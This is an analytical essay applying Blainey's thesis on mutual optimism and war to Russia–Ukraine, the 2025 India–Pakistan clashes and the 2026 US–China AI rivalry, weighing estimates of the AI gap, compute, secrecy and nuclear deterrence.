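Both governments learned a great deal in the first weeks of the war. By early April 2022 Russia had withdrawn from around Kyiv, and its negotiators had been discussing a treaty with the Ukrainians in Istanbul. Ukraine would have become neutral in exchange for guarantees from a group of powers that included Russia. Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko, who later studied the drafts, found that the Russians wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed, which would have let Russia veto any help for Ukraine against a Russian attack. Russia also wanted to limit the Ukrainian army to 85,000 soldiers, while Ukraine proposed 250,000.

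The talks failed, and over the next eighteen months the advantage shifted between the two sides. Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in September 2022 and the city of Kherson in November. Its leaders now demanded that Russia leave all of Ukraine, including Crimea. Russia called up 300,000 reservists. In 2023 a large Ukrainian offensive in the south failed to break through, and Russian forces then advanced slowly for two years. In the learning models, alternating successes and failures hardly change what either side believes about its chances.

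The fighting did not become any clearer in 2026 either. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front daily, Russia lost more ground than it gained in both September and October. In October, Russian forces took or consolidated about 140 square kilometres and lost 167, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*. But Putin claimed that his army had gained 1,301 square kilometres in September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported in *Russia Will "Liberate" All of Donetsk Region Sooner Than Expected*. For November, ISW found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, cited by Smart and Pfarrer (2026) in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, while Kostenko (2026) reported a net Russian loss in *Ukrainian Forces Won Back 88 km² in November*. For the whole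 year, Russia claims about 6,500 square kilometres and the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, admits to about 1,700, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026, not the 6,500*.

| Period in 2026 | Whose figure | Net change in Russian-held land (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| September | Putin | +1,301 |
| September | ISW | A loss |
| October | ISW | −27 |
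| November | ISW | Just under +20 |
| November | Kostenko | −88 |
| January to early December | Russia | About +6,500 |
| January to early December | Ukraine's commander | About +1,700 |

Some of the gap is propaganda, but honest reports can also mislead. Smart and Pfarrer point out that Russian troops took or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometres in November, so a Russian commander could truthfully report an advance while Ukrainians were pushing back the unit next to his. If only reports of advances reach Moscow, Putin may sincerely believe a figure far above the net gain.

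The disagreement matters because the negotiators are arguing over land that Russia has not taken. On 19 November Putin called Ukraine's wish to keep the last 10 per cent of Donbas pointless, as RT (2026) reported in *Putin Considers Ukraine's Wish to Keep 10% of Donbas Pointless*. Donbas covers about 53,000 square kilometres, so the last 10 per cent is roughly 5,300. Russia's army would need about nine months to take that much at the pace Russia claims for 2026, about three years at the pace Drapatyi gives, and more than twenty years at ISW's pace for November. These estimates are rough, since many of Russia's gains lie outside Donbas and the remaining towns are heavily fortified. But they explain why Putin might regard the land as nearly his already while Ukraine sees no reason to give it away.

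Reports of Putin's private views suggest that his confidence is real. In September a person close to the Kremlin told Reuters that Putin believed Russia could take the rest of the Donetsk region by the end of the year, according to NV's *Putin believes Russia can seize rest of Donetsk Oblast by year-end* (2026). By December that looked very unlikely. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it 80 to 95 per cent likely that Russia's autumn offensive in Donbas had run out of strength. Ukraine's general staff put Russian losses at 54,400 killed or seriously wounded in October and 68,104 in November, the highest monthly totals of the war by its count. Armies have an incentive to exaggerate enemy losses, and these figures leave out Ukraine's own, so they are a poor measure of which side is closer to exhaustion.

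Both governments can also hope for help or relief from abroad. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year* that Zelensky planned to ask the new Democratic Congress for more military aid in January. A government that expects its position to improve in a few weeks has little reason to accept terms that reflect its position today. Weisiger's finding about leaders also applies here, since Putin, who started the war on a mistaken estimate, was still in power.

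### Distrust of any guarantee

Even if Putin and Zelensky agreed about who was winning, they would struggle to trust a treaty. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 by annexing Crimea. Two ceasefire agreements for Donbas, negotiated in Minsk in 2014 and 2015, also failed. Putin distrusts the West too, and argues that Ukraine and its allies used the Minsk agreements to gain time to arm.

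Guarantees were still a central subject of the talks in late 2026. Delegations from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). Davyd Arakhamia, one of the Ukrainian negotiators, still said that a deal was possible before the New Year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). European, Ukrainian and American officials met online on 4 December to prepare a common position, particularly on guarantees, and Britain and France accused Russia of stalling, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026). On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round of talks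 before the New Year.

European governments have designed their proposals around the danger that Russia will break its word. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes a plan with separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring and guarantees, and a "snapback" that would restore sanctions if Russia violated an agreement. This would make a breach more expensive for Russia, though Russia has already fought for years under heavy sanctions.

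The two obstacles are hard to separate because both concern the same land. The part of Donetsk that Ukraine still holds contains its strongest line of fortified towns. If the Ukrainians thought Russia would capture those towns within a year anyway, they might give them up to save lives. But they would also have to consider that Russia could start its next attack from beyond the fortifications. The Finns had to consider the same risk when Stalin asked for their islands in 1939. Either obstacle could also explain the dispute over a ceasefire. France and the three Baltic states called for an immediate one in December, while the Kremlin says it wants peace and not a temporary truce (RBC, 2026, *France, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania Call on Russia for an Immediate Ceasefire*). Russia may fear that Ukraine would rearm during a truce, or it may expect to gain more by fighting.

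Disagreement about strength seems a more immediate obstacle to peace than distrust. Putin is asking for land that his army has so far failed to take, and a Ukrainian government that expects to hold that land would not give it up in return for any security guarantee, however reliable. If Russia agreed to stop at the present front line and the talks still failed, distrust would be the better explanation. Something close to this happened in the spring of 2022, when Russia had just suffered a serious defeat and the Istanbul negotiations stalled over who would defend Ukraine if it were attacked again. So agreement about the battlefield probably would not end the war on its own.

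### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it called terrorist camps. The two air forces fought a large battle that night, and drone and missile attacks followed. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, Pakistan fired at Indian ones, and the two countries stopped fighting that evening.

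Neither India nor Pakistan seems to have expected to conquer territory. India described its first strikes as measured and non-escalatory, which suggests that it hoped to punish Pakistan without starting a larger fight. Pakistan's information minister had announced a week earlier that an Indian attack was imminent, and his government was determined to respond. So they disagreed less about who would win a full-scale war than about whether India could strike without suffering retaliation.

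India did underestimate its enemy in one respect. Pakistani pilots were flying Chinese J-10 fighters with long-range PL-15 missiles, which no air force had used in combat before. Indian officials later told Reuters that their pilots had believed the missile's range was much shorter than it was, and thought they were safely out of reach. This is a good example of how private information about an untested weapon can produce a large disagreement about strength. The mistake explains India's losses better than its decision to strike, since India had also attacked Pakistan in 2019, before Pakistan had these weapons.

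Both countries declared success afterwards. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, later raising the figure to six, and promoted its army chief to field marshal. India's most senior officer admitted some losses three weeks later without giving a number. India pointed to the damage to Pakistan's air bases, and in August its air force chief claimed India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denied. The two governments also disagreed about how the fighting had stopped. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, and Pakistan thanked him, but India said the two armies had settled it directly.

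There is little sign that India and Pakistan agreed about their relative strength when they stopped fighting. The bargaining model explains more simply why they stopped, because rivals who disagree about who would win can still settle once they expect further fighting to do them too much harm. By 10 May missiles were landing on air bases, and each side had reason to fear that the other would use nuclear weapons.

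Blainey could reasonably reply that he too took the expected costs of fighting into account, though this makes his thesis broader than his best-known sentence suggests. He could also reasonably say that the conflict was too small to count as a war, since it killed far fewer than 1,000 soldiers, the minimum in most statistical studies. But then the conflict would not be evidence for his thesis either.

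His theory is more useful for predicting what may happen next. An indecisive fight that leaves both sides confident should lead to a short peace. Both governments also claimed success after an Indian air strike and a Pakistani response in February 2019, and their next conflict, six years later, was much larger.

### Where the thesis fits

The invasion of Ukraine best fits Blainey's account of how wars begin. Russia's preparations show that it expected an easy victory, while Ukraine thought resistance worthwhile. The Gulf War also fits, but only if relative strength includes a government's willingness to fight and bear losses. Under that definition, Iraq's leaders could disagree with their opponents about relative strength without believing that Iraq had the better army. The outbreak of fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 fits less well, because the two countries seem to have been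 competing over how much each could do to the other without a full-scale war.

These wars give less support to Blainey's claim that wars end when the two sides agree about their relative strength. Saddam lost Kuwait in six weeks but told his advisers he had won. For peace, it was enough that he no longer held the country and knew the Americans would defend it. Nearly five years of fighting in Ukraine have produced neither an agreement about strength nor peace, which is consistent with the thesis but equally consistent with a theory based on distrust. The ceasefire between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the clearest counterexample, because the two governments stopped fighting within four days despite incompatible accounts of who had won.

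## The AI rivalry in 2026: what the thesis predicts and whether the rivals disagree

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, predicts that the contest will shape the global balance of power for decades. The two countries have not fought each other since the Korean War, so their AI rivalry cannot test Blainey's thesis. But the thesis implies which developments would be dangerous, and there is considerable evidence about whether Americans and Chinese disagree over who is ahead.

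An AI lead is one state's advantage over another in the capability of its most advanced AI systems and in the means to use them, such as data centres, electricity, and organisations that know what to do with the systems. A state with an AI lead would not necessarily do better in a war.

### Four predictions

The following predictions apply Blainey's argument to AI and are not forecasts of his own.

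If Blainey is right, the danger of war depends on how far the two governments' estimates of their relative strength diverge, rather than on the size of the AI lead. A two-year American lead that Beijing recognises should be safer than a two-month lead that each government believes is its own. Blainey argues that this disagreement matters only if the two states also have a serious dispute, as the United States and China do over Taiwan. AI may make that dispute worse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) suggests that the chip industry might make the island more important to the United States.

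If both governments acknowledge a lead in AI and agree that it would matter in a war, the weaker one should concede without a fight. Lindsay, who studies international relations, draws this conclusion from the bargaining model, for which he cites Blainey among others. War then becomes less likely, but the stronger state can more easily get its way by threats.

Secrecy and rapid change should increase the danger, because secrecy leaves each government with information the other lacks and rapid change makes even good estimates outdated. A 2026 report from JPMorganChase gives the example of Mythos, an AI model that found software weaknesses the best human experts had missed. The bank's analysts thought this could widen the gap between states "overnight", and that the gap would change again once China developed something similar. A government's estimate of its rival could then become as wrong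 in six months as French ministers' estimate of Prussia did over several years.

Confidence in a quick victory with few losses should be a warning sign, because it makes a government more hopeful of winning and less worried about losses, and both narrow the bargaining range. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a leader who preferred war would have to believe that the fighting would stay limited, or that with AI their country could win before the enemy used its nuclear weapons.

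### What a lead is worth in war

Washington and Beijing could disagree about who has the better AI and about how much AI adds to military strength. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each would have a 50% chance of winning a war if neither had advanced AI. Washington believes it is eight months ahead and that each month of lead adds four percentage points to its chance of winning. Beijing believes the American lead is only four months and that each month adds one point.

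| What the two governments disagree about | Washington's estimate of its own chance | Beijing's estimate of its own chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the lead and its value | 82% | 46% | 128% |
| Only its value (both put the lead at eight months) | 82% | 42% | 124% |
| Only its length (both value a month at one point) | 58% | 46% | 104% |
| Neither | 58% | 42% | 100% |

If the two sides would lose a combined 20 per cent of the stake by going to war, they can reach a settlement only when the total is 120 per cent or less. Agreeing that the lead is eight months would leave the total above that limit, but agreeing on the lead's value would bring it low enough, to 116 per cent even if they settled on Washington's figure of four points a month.

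The size of the lead can therefore matter, because it multiplies any disagreement about what AI is worth. If both governments estimated the lead at four months but still disagreed about its value, the total would be 112 rather than 124.

Lindsay thinks the military value of AI is very hard to judge. In a paper for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, he criticises the idea that more data, better chips and better algorithms lead directly to more military power. Armies had to change their doctrine, and countries their defence industries, before they could make good use of gunpowder and aircraft. Not every country managed this, and some that did still lost their wars. The United States had much more advanced forces than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet failed to win decisively. Lindsay adds that commercial AI may perform badly in war because armies, unlike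 businesses, cannot rely on contracts and courts.

If Lindsay is right, the military value of AI is much harder to estimate than the size of the lead. Researchers can give two AI models the same questions and compare the answers, but they cannot find out in peacetime how well two armies would use those models against each other.

AI could also make it harder to judge an enemy's resolve. When a government sends machines to fight, its enemy cannot tell whether it chose them because they are effective or because it fears casualties. Saddam Hussein believed that Americans would not accept heavy losses, and an army of drones might lead another leader to think the same. AI's effect on the appeal of war is also uncertain, because machines may make war more attractive to a state by reducing its own losses, or less attractive to its enemy by increasing the enemy's losses. In Ukraine, both sides have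 used drones in a long war of attrition.

Michael O'Hanlon, a military analyst, worries more about leaders who think they know what a new technology can do. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, he warns that wars often start when an aggressor has a theory of how to win quickly and fairly easily, and that such theories often rely on new technology. Germany trusted its railways in 1914, as the Americans did their helicopters and bombers in Vietnam. In 2003, the Americans hoped that precision weapons would make Iraq easy to conquer. O'Hanlon thinks AI could tempt leaders in the same way, because it might seem to offer a quick way to kill or cut off the enemy's leadership. He argues that a partial advantage in AI will not make war easy, whoever has it.

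This is close to Blainey's view of optimism before wars. Like much of Blainey's evidence, O'Hanlon's examples all come from wars, but governments often acquire new weapons without attacking anyone. O'Hanlon also accepts that rapid victories sometimes happen, so a leader who expects one isn't always wrong.

Two governments may also be at different stages of learning about the same technology. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods", when people think a new technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. He applies these ideas to AI in nuclear forces, but they could hold for other military uses. If one army is in a hype period and the other has a trust gap, the first will overrate the same system that the second underrates. Smaller wars could correct some of these errors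 by showing what military AI can do. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, agree that such wars demonstrate and spread new capabilities, but they expect the wars mainly to speed up military competition.

### What each side can see

Training and running advanced AI models takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which comes from data centres full of specialised chips. These buildings are too large to hide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images, measured the cooling units on the buildings, and worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had as much compute as 81,000 of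 Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye are 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. Even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of their estimate for Colossus 2, so the uncertainty does not affect which is larger.

Other figures also show an American lead in compute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, and think American export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. China's advantage is in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap.

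The models are also partly visible. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and test them. Egypt Independent reported that Chinese companies have led global downloads of freely available models.

The US government tests Chinese models too. In April its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, meaning roughly that the best American models had reached its level that much earlier.

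American companies mostly keep their best models' weights private, but Chinese laboratories can still learn from the models' answers. According to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Analysts thought distillation only partly explained the narrowing gap, and that Chinese laboratories had also become more efficient.

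Two governments could agree about the gap between American and Chinese models today and still disagree about next year's, because the two explanations imply different futures. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying, they can follow the Americans but will struggle to pass them, and they will fall back if American companies stop the copying. If they have found more efficient methods, they might overtake the Americans once they have more chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

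Rankings also change within weeks. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came third in the world in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on that index.

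### What stays secret

CAISI compared models that the public can use, but the leading American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. If they typically hold a model for three months before release, and Chinese laboratories release theirs immediately, an eight-month gap between public models means an eleven-month gap between the laboratories' best models. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, in which case the eight-month estimate could be about right.

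An unreleased model that could find unknown weaknesses in software, as Mythos did, would be private information of the kind Fearon described. Lindsay explains that a government could not easily use such a model to win concessions, because a threat precise enough to be convincing would also reveal how the enemy could protect itself. The same problem applies to cyber weapons and other capabilities that depend on surprise. He expects more miscalculation and failures of deterrence if AI makes a state stronger in ways its rival can't see.

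Chinese officials can guess that the unreleased American models are better than the public ones, but not by how much. They might overestimate the difference as easily as underestimate it, and a government that overestimates its rival is less likely to fight.

China's compute is also partly hidden. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without requiring sellers to identify their customers. Chinese companies can also rent compute from data centres abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes the amount as unknown because the providers do not publish it and apparently do not report it to the US government. Satellite images of sites such as Horinger therefore miss part of the compute that Chinese developers use.

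### The estimates side by side

Americans mostly described the gap in months. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute did so at a House hearing in April, according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, did the same at a Harvard forum covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3, some analysts talked of weeks, according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index used a percentage, according to MeriTalk (2026), as did the state-owned China Daily in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave the widest range in remarks to investors that leaked in July, according to Li's *DeepSeek's Liang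 Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026).

| When (2026) | Who | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% |
| April | Mahmood | About 7 months |
| April | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May, leaked in July | Liang | 6 to 18 months |
| July | Analysts, on Kimi K3 | Possibly only weeks |
| October | Sullivan | About 6 months |
| October | China Daily | About 3% |
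| November | Ahmed | Up to 9 months |

All of them put the United States ahead, although the AI Index also found that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. Much of the variation in their estimates of the gap comes from what they measured. A gap of 3 per cent and a gap of eight months may even be the same gap. Suppose the best American model answers 97 per cent of a test's questions correctly and the best Chinese model 94 per cent. The Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes, although the scores are only three points apart, and the Americans may have needed eight months to get from 94 to 97.

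The gap also depends on the task. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks a week after its release. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. One of the tests shows a model a weakness in a piece of software and measures whether it can build a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Cyberattack ability has more to do with strength in war than a general ranking does, and these scores suggest a much wider gap than "weeks".

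Developers prefer tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models, but the model did worse in CAISI's private tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had mixed results even on the 35 tests the company chose. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

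Rendall and colleagues argue that these difficulties could contribute to a war. AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and they consider the existing tests of it imprecise and often wrong. They therefore expect different parties to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, so two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers. Leaders would have to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data very quickly, which would make miscalculation more likely.

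The range of estimates in 2026 supports what Rendall and colleagues say about measurement, but not yet what they say about mutual optimism. Mutual optimism requires each side to overestimate its relative strength, and several of the best-informed Chinese experts were pessimistic. In January, heads of Chinese laboratories gave sober assessments, which eWeek reported in *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). According to Egypt Independent, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said it was "already very optimistic" to give a Chinese company a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, thought the gap might be growing.

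### Public statements and real beliefs

The people who gave these estimates often had reasons to exaggerate. President Trump said in September that "we are leading China, and all others". Anthropic wrote in a 2026 essay that the United States and its allies were competing from a position of great strength, but warned that China could catch up or even overtake them if they made it easier for China to do so. An American AI company has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, so the warning is weak evidence of how close China is. The warning resembles American fears of a Soviet "missile gap" in the 1950s.

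Liang's remarks are better evidence because he was asking investors for money when he admitted that China was behind. He blamed a shortage of compute rather than of talent. But nobody has authenticated the transcript. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) describes it as "claiming to be" a record of a four-hour online meeting in May. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that, days after the remarks spread online, DeepSeek told investors it was suspending its next fundraising round. One might expect such a pause if the remarks were real, but a convincing forgery could have had the same effect.

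Chinese officials said less about the size of the gap. ABC News reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could help people find weaknesses in computer systems and turn them into weapons. He was hardly underrating the American models, although a security minister has reasons to stress foreign threats. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays some Chinese experts' claim that both sides in the American debate about slowing AI down want to contain China and are anxious about competing with it. In Levy's terms, this is a disagreement about intentions rather than capabilities.

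There is little sign that the two countries seriously disagree about who has the better models, but they may disagree more about what better models are worth. At the April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, said that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century". Kyle Chan, who also testified to Congress that month, said Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He said they were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Shen (2026) reports in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* that experts think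 China leads in everyday AI applications, so it may be doing well by Beijing's standard.

A Chinese official could therefore accept that American models are eight months ahead and still believe China is winning in the ways that matter, while an American official could take the same lead as proof that the United States is winning. This difference in interpretation might also help explain why China has kept its claim to Taiwan even though many Chinese experts acknowledge the American lead. Blainey would expect Beijing to make concessions only if it thought the lead would decide a war, and it may think ships, missiles and distance matter more.

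But Alperovitch and Chan were talking mainly about technology and the economy, and neither was estimating who would win a war over Taiwan. Chan added that China's military and security agencies had long wanted to use AI for attack and defence. The best evidence of a dangerous disagreement would be secret war plans in which both armies counted on AI for a quick victory. Historians found such evidence of German confidence in 1914 and Russian confidence in 2022, but mostly after the wars had started.

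## Would a clear AI lead make agreement easier?

Blainey thought rival governments were more likely to agree about their relative strength when one side was clearly stronger. By that reasoning, a long AI lead that both governments recognise should be safer than a close race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons both to believe this and to doubt it. The American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned its five papers.

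### A long wait or a fast race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is to building it. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate, so faster and more visible progress could make relations more stable. Like Blainey, she attributes the danger to governments' misjudgments rather than to the weapons themselves.

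Kreps assumes moderate transparency. Other governments and leading companies must be able to see how well new models score on tests, how much compute developers use to train them, and similar signs of progress, even if the models and their training data stay secret. She admits this may be hard to achieve, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

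Without that transparency, faster AI progress may not help. Suppose each government's information about the other is always three months old. If AI improves twice as fast, the uncertain period lasts half as long, but the rival's models improve twice as much in those three months. Small disagreements about relative strength are harmless if war would be destructive enough, but large ones are dangerous, so a shorter period with larger errors could be worse.

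Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the race is the danger, because developers who fear falling behind will cut corners. He points out that by 2025 companies were giving outsiders days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. The three leading companies wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He expects the same pressure to affect armies.

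Kreps and Brundage mostly worry about different things, although the volume's editors present them as opponents. Kreps is mainly concerned with uncertainty about a rival's strength, which careful testing would not reduce, and Brundage with faulty systems misfiring, which better estimates of that strength would not prevent. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty to shorten. By contrast, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

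One of Brundage's scenarios would be hard to reconcile with Blainey's claim that no war is accidental. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone can stop them. Blainey could answer that the leaders would still choose whether to keep fighting. But they would be choosing after an attack that neither had ordered, and each might reasonably think the other had ordered it.

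### What leaders believe about AGI

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, cites Blainey's book as evidence that wars do not start by accident. He argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how close it is or what it can do. A lead that is obvious to engineers will therefore not bring agreement unless political leaders on both sides also see it and draw similar conclusions.

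Mueller advises a state that is ahead in AI not to exaggerate the military power of AGI if its rival is already nervous. He doubts that the American government could follow this advice, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors, and their claims get more attention than the government's. Chinese intelligence may then include those claims in its reports.

The same lead might also alarm some leaders but not others. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to use the technology better. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private laboratory had built.

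### What nuclear weapons change

In his paper for the volume, Fearon argues that AGI will not let one nuclear power conquer another. Conquest would require AGI to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The enemy could make the task harder by using decoys or by disconnecting the computers that control its weapons from outside networks. Missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by undersea drone or in a smuggler's cargo.

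A state with a large AI lead might win battles and still be unable to dictate terms. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid the side with better forces. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but the Americans have been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

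Washington and Beijing could agree exactly on the size of an AI lead and its effect on a battle for Taiwan, and still disagree about who would back down first. That possibility weakens the prediction that the side behind in AI will concede.

Nuclear weapons also allow governments to disagree more widely without going to war. This is an inference from Fearon's 1995 model, which he does not use in his paper on AGI. In the made-up example, Washington and Beijing put their own chances of winning at 82 and 46 per cent. These add up to 128 per cent, 28 points too many, so the two can settle only if a war's combined cost to them would be at least 28 per cent of the stake. Suppose a conventional war would cost each side 10 per cent of the stake, and a nuclear war would cost each a further ten times the stake. Suppose also that they disagree just as much about who would gain from sabotage or a cyberattack.

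| What both governments expect | Cost to each side, as a share of the stake | Combined cost | Can they still settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or a cyberattack | 2% | 4% | No |
| Conventional war with no nuclear risk | 10% | 20% | No |
| Conventional war with a 1% risk of nuclear war | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| Certain nuclear war | 1,010% | 2,020% | Yes, however optimistic they are |

A nuclear risk of 0.4 per cent would be just enough to make a settlement possible. When both sides would lose almost everything in a war, their disagreement about AI hardly affects whether an acceptable deal exists.

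The result depends on both governments fearing nuclear war. If both saw a 1 per cent risk, Washington would accept as little as 62 per cent of the stake and Beijing would concede up to 74. If Washington came to believe that AI had made it safe from retaliation, while Beijing still saw the same risk, Washington would demand at least 72 per cent. The range of possible deals would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2. A false belief in a perfect first strike could therefore remove most of the room for a deal, even if Fearon is right that no such strike is possible.

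The table also shows why nuclear weapons give less protection against smaller attacks. An attacker would risk little by damaging a data centre or corrupting a model, particularly if it expected to stay hidden, and few governments would believe a threat to respond with nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks the nuclear risk is slight below some level of attack, although neither side can be sure where that level is. An attacker that misjudged it could start a much larger war.

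Coercion is difficult for a different reason. Even when a deal exists, governments may not reach it, because each may hold out hoping that fear of nuclear war will make the other give way. The more destructive a war would be, the more tempting this gamble becomes for a government that thinks its rival is more frightened.

AI may also make governments less confident about smaller wars. Fearon points out that if each side can break into the other's military computers, neither can be sure that its own forces will work as planned, and that this doubt would mildly favor peace. If only one side can break in, it may have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

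### A lead that is clear and growing

A clear lead could itself cause a war if both governments expect it to grow. The state that is falling behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance, as Fearon argued about declining states in 1995.

AI could make this problem unusually severe. Suppose a state about to build superintelligence promises to share the economic benefits and leave its rival alone. The rival would much rather accept this than fight. But superintelligence might let the state's economy outgrow all others, or give it a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons. The state would then have little to fear from the usual punishments for breaking a treaty, such as losing trade or military cooperation. Its promise would be hard to believe, so the rival might attack first, even though both governments agreed about who was ahead and by how much.

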